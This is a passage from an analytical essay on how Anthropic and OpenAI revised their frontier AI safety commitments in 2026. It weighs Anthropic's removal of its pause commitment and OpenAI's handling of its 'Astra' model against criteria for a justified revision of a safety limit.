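A justified revision rests on evidence about the hazard, comes from a procedure that can also tighten the limit, and holds up when compared with the original limit. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment does poorly on the first criterion because the company did not present evidence that its next models would be safer than it had feared. Its main argument was about the disadvantages of stopping alone. Anthropic replies that falling behind would be dangerous because less careful companies would then lead. That may be true, but it is a forecast about rivals, and a company that wants to continue for commercial reasons could make the same forecast.

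The procedure has tightened some things, including outside review and the coverage of internal models, but the total change is large. In 2023 Anthropic had to pause if it failed to provide adequate safeguards, and by 2026 the requirement to pause also depended on what its competitors were doing. Anthropic made the largest change, version 3.0, all at once and gave its reasons, so "drift" describes it poorly. The word describes the smaller changes before and after somewhat better, although Anthropic gave safety reasons for most of those.

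Outsiders cannot tell whether the risk rose as a result. Anthropic's existing safeguards stayed in place, and there is no public evidence that it has since released a model that the old policy would have stopped. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August 2026 that, by its own assessment, its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report.

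OpenAI's decision rests on better evidence, since attack tests and refusal rates concern the hazard and bad results could have delayed the release further. The decision is harder to compare with the original limit. Under the 2023 framework, Astra would have needed a risk score of "medium" or below after safeguards, but OpenAI no longer uses that score. The framework calls for an assessment of the remaining risk, but the September announcements give only the conclusion that it is low enough. From the announcements alone, readers cannot check whether the safeguards met a standard or the standard became whatever the safeguards achieved.

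Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not believe any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's delay is only weak evidence against him, because it lasted weeks and the Hugging Face breach caused part of it. The difference in delay may explain why OpenAI's threshold held and Anthropic's did not. Anthropic expected its next thresholds to set it back years, and staff felt pressure to find that no model had crossed them. OpenAI could admit that Astra was Critical because doing so set it back less than a month. It kept the delay that short partly because it could decide for itself what "sufficiently" meant.
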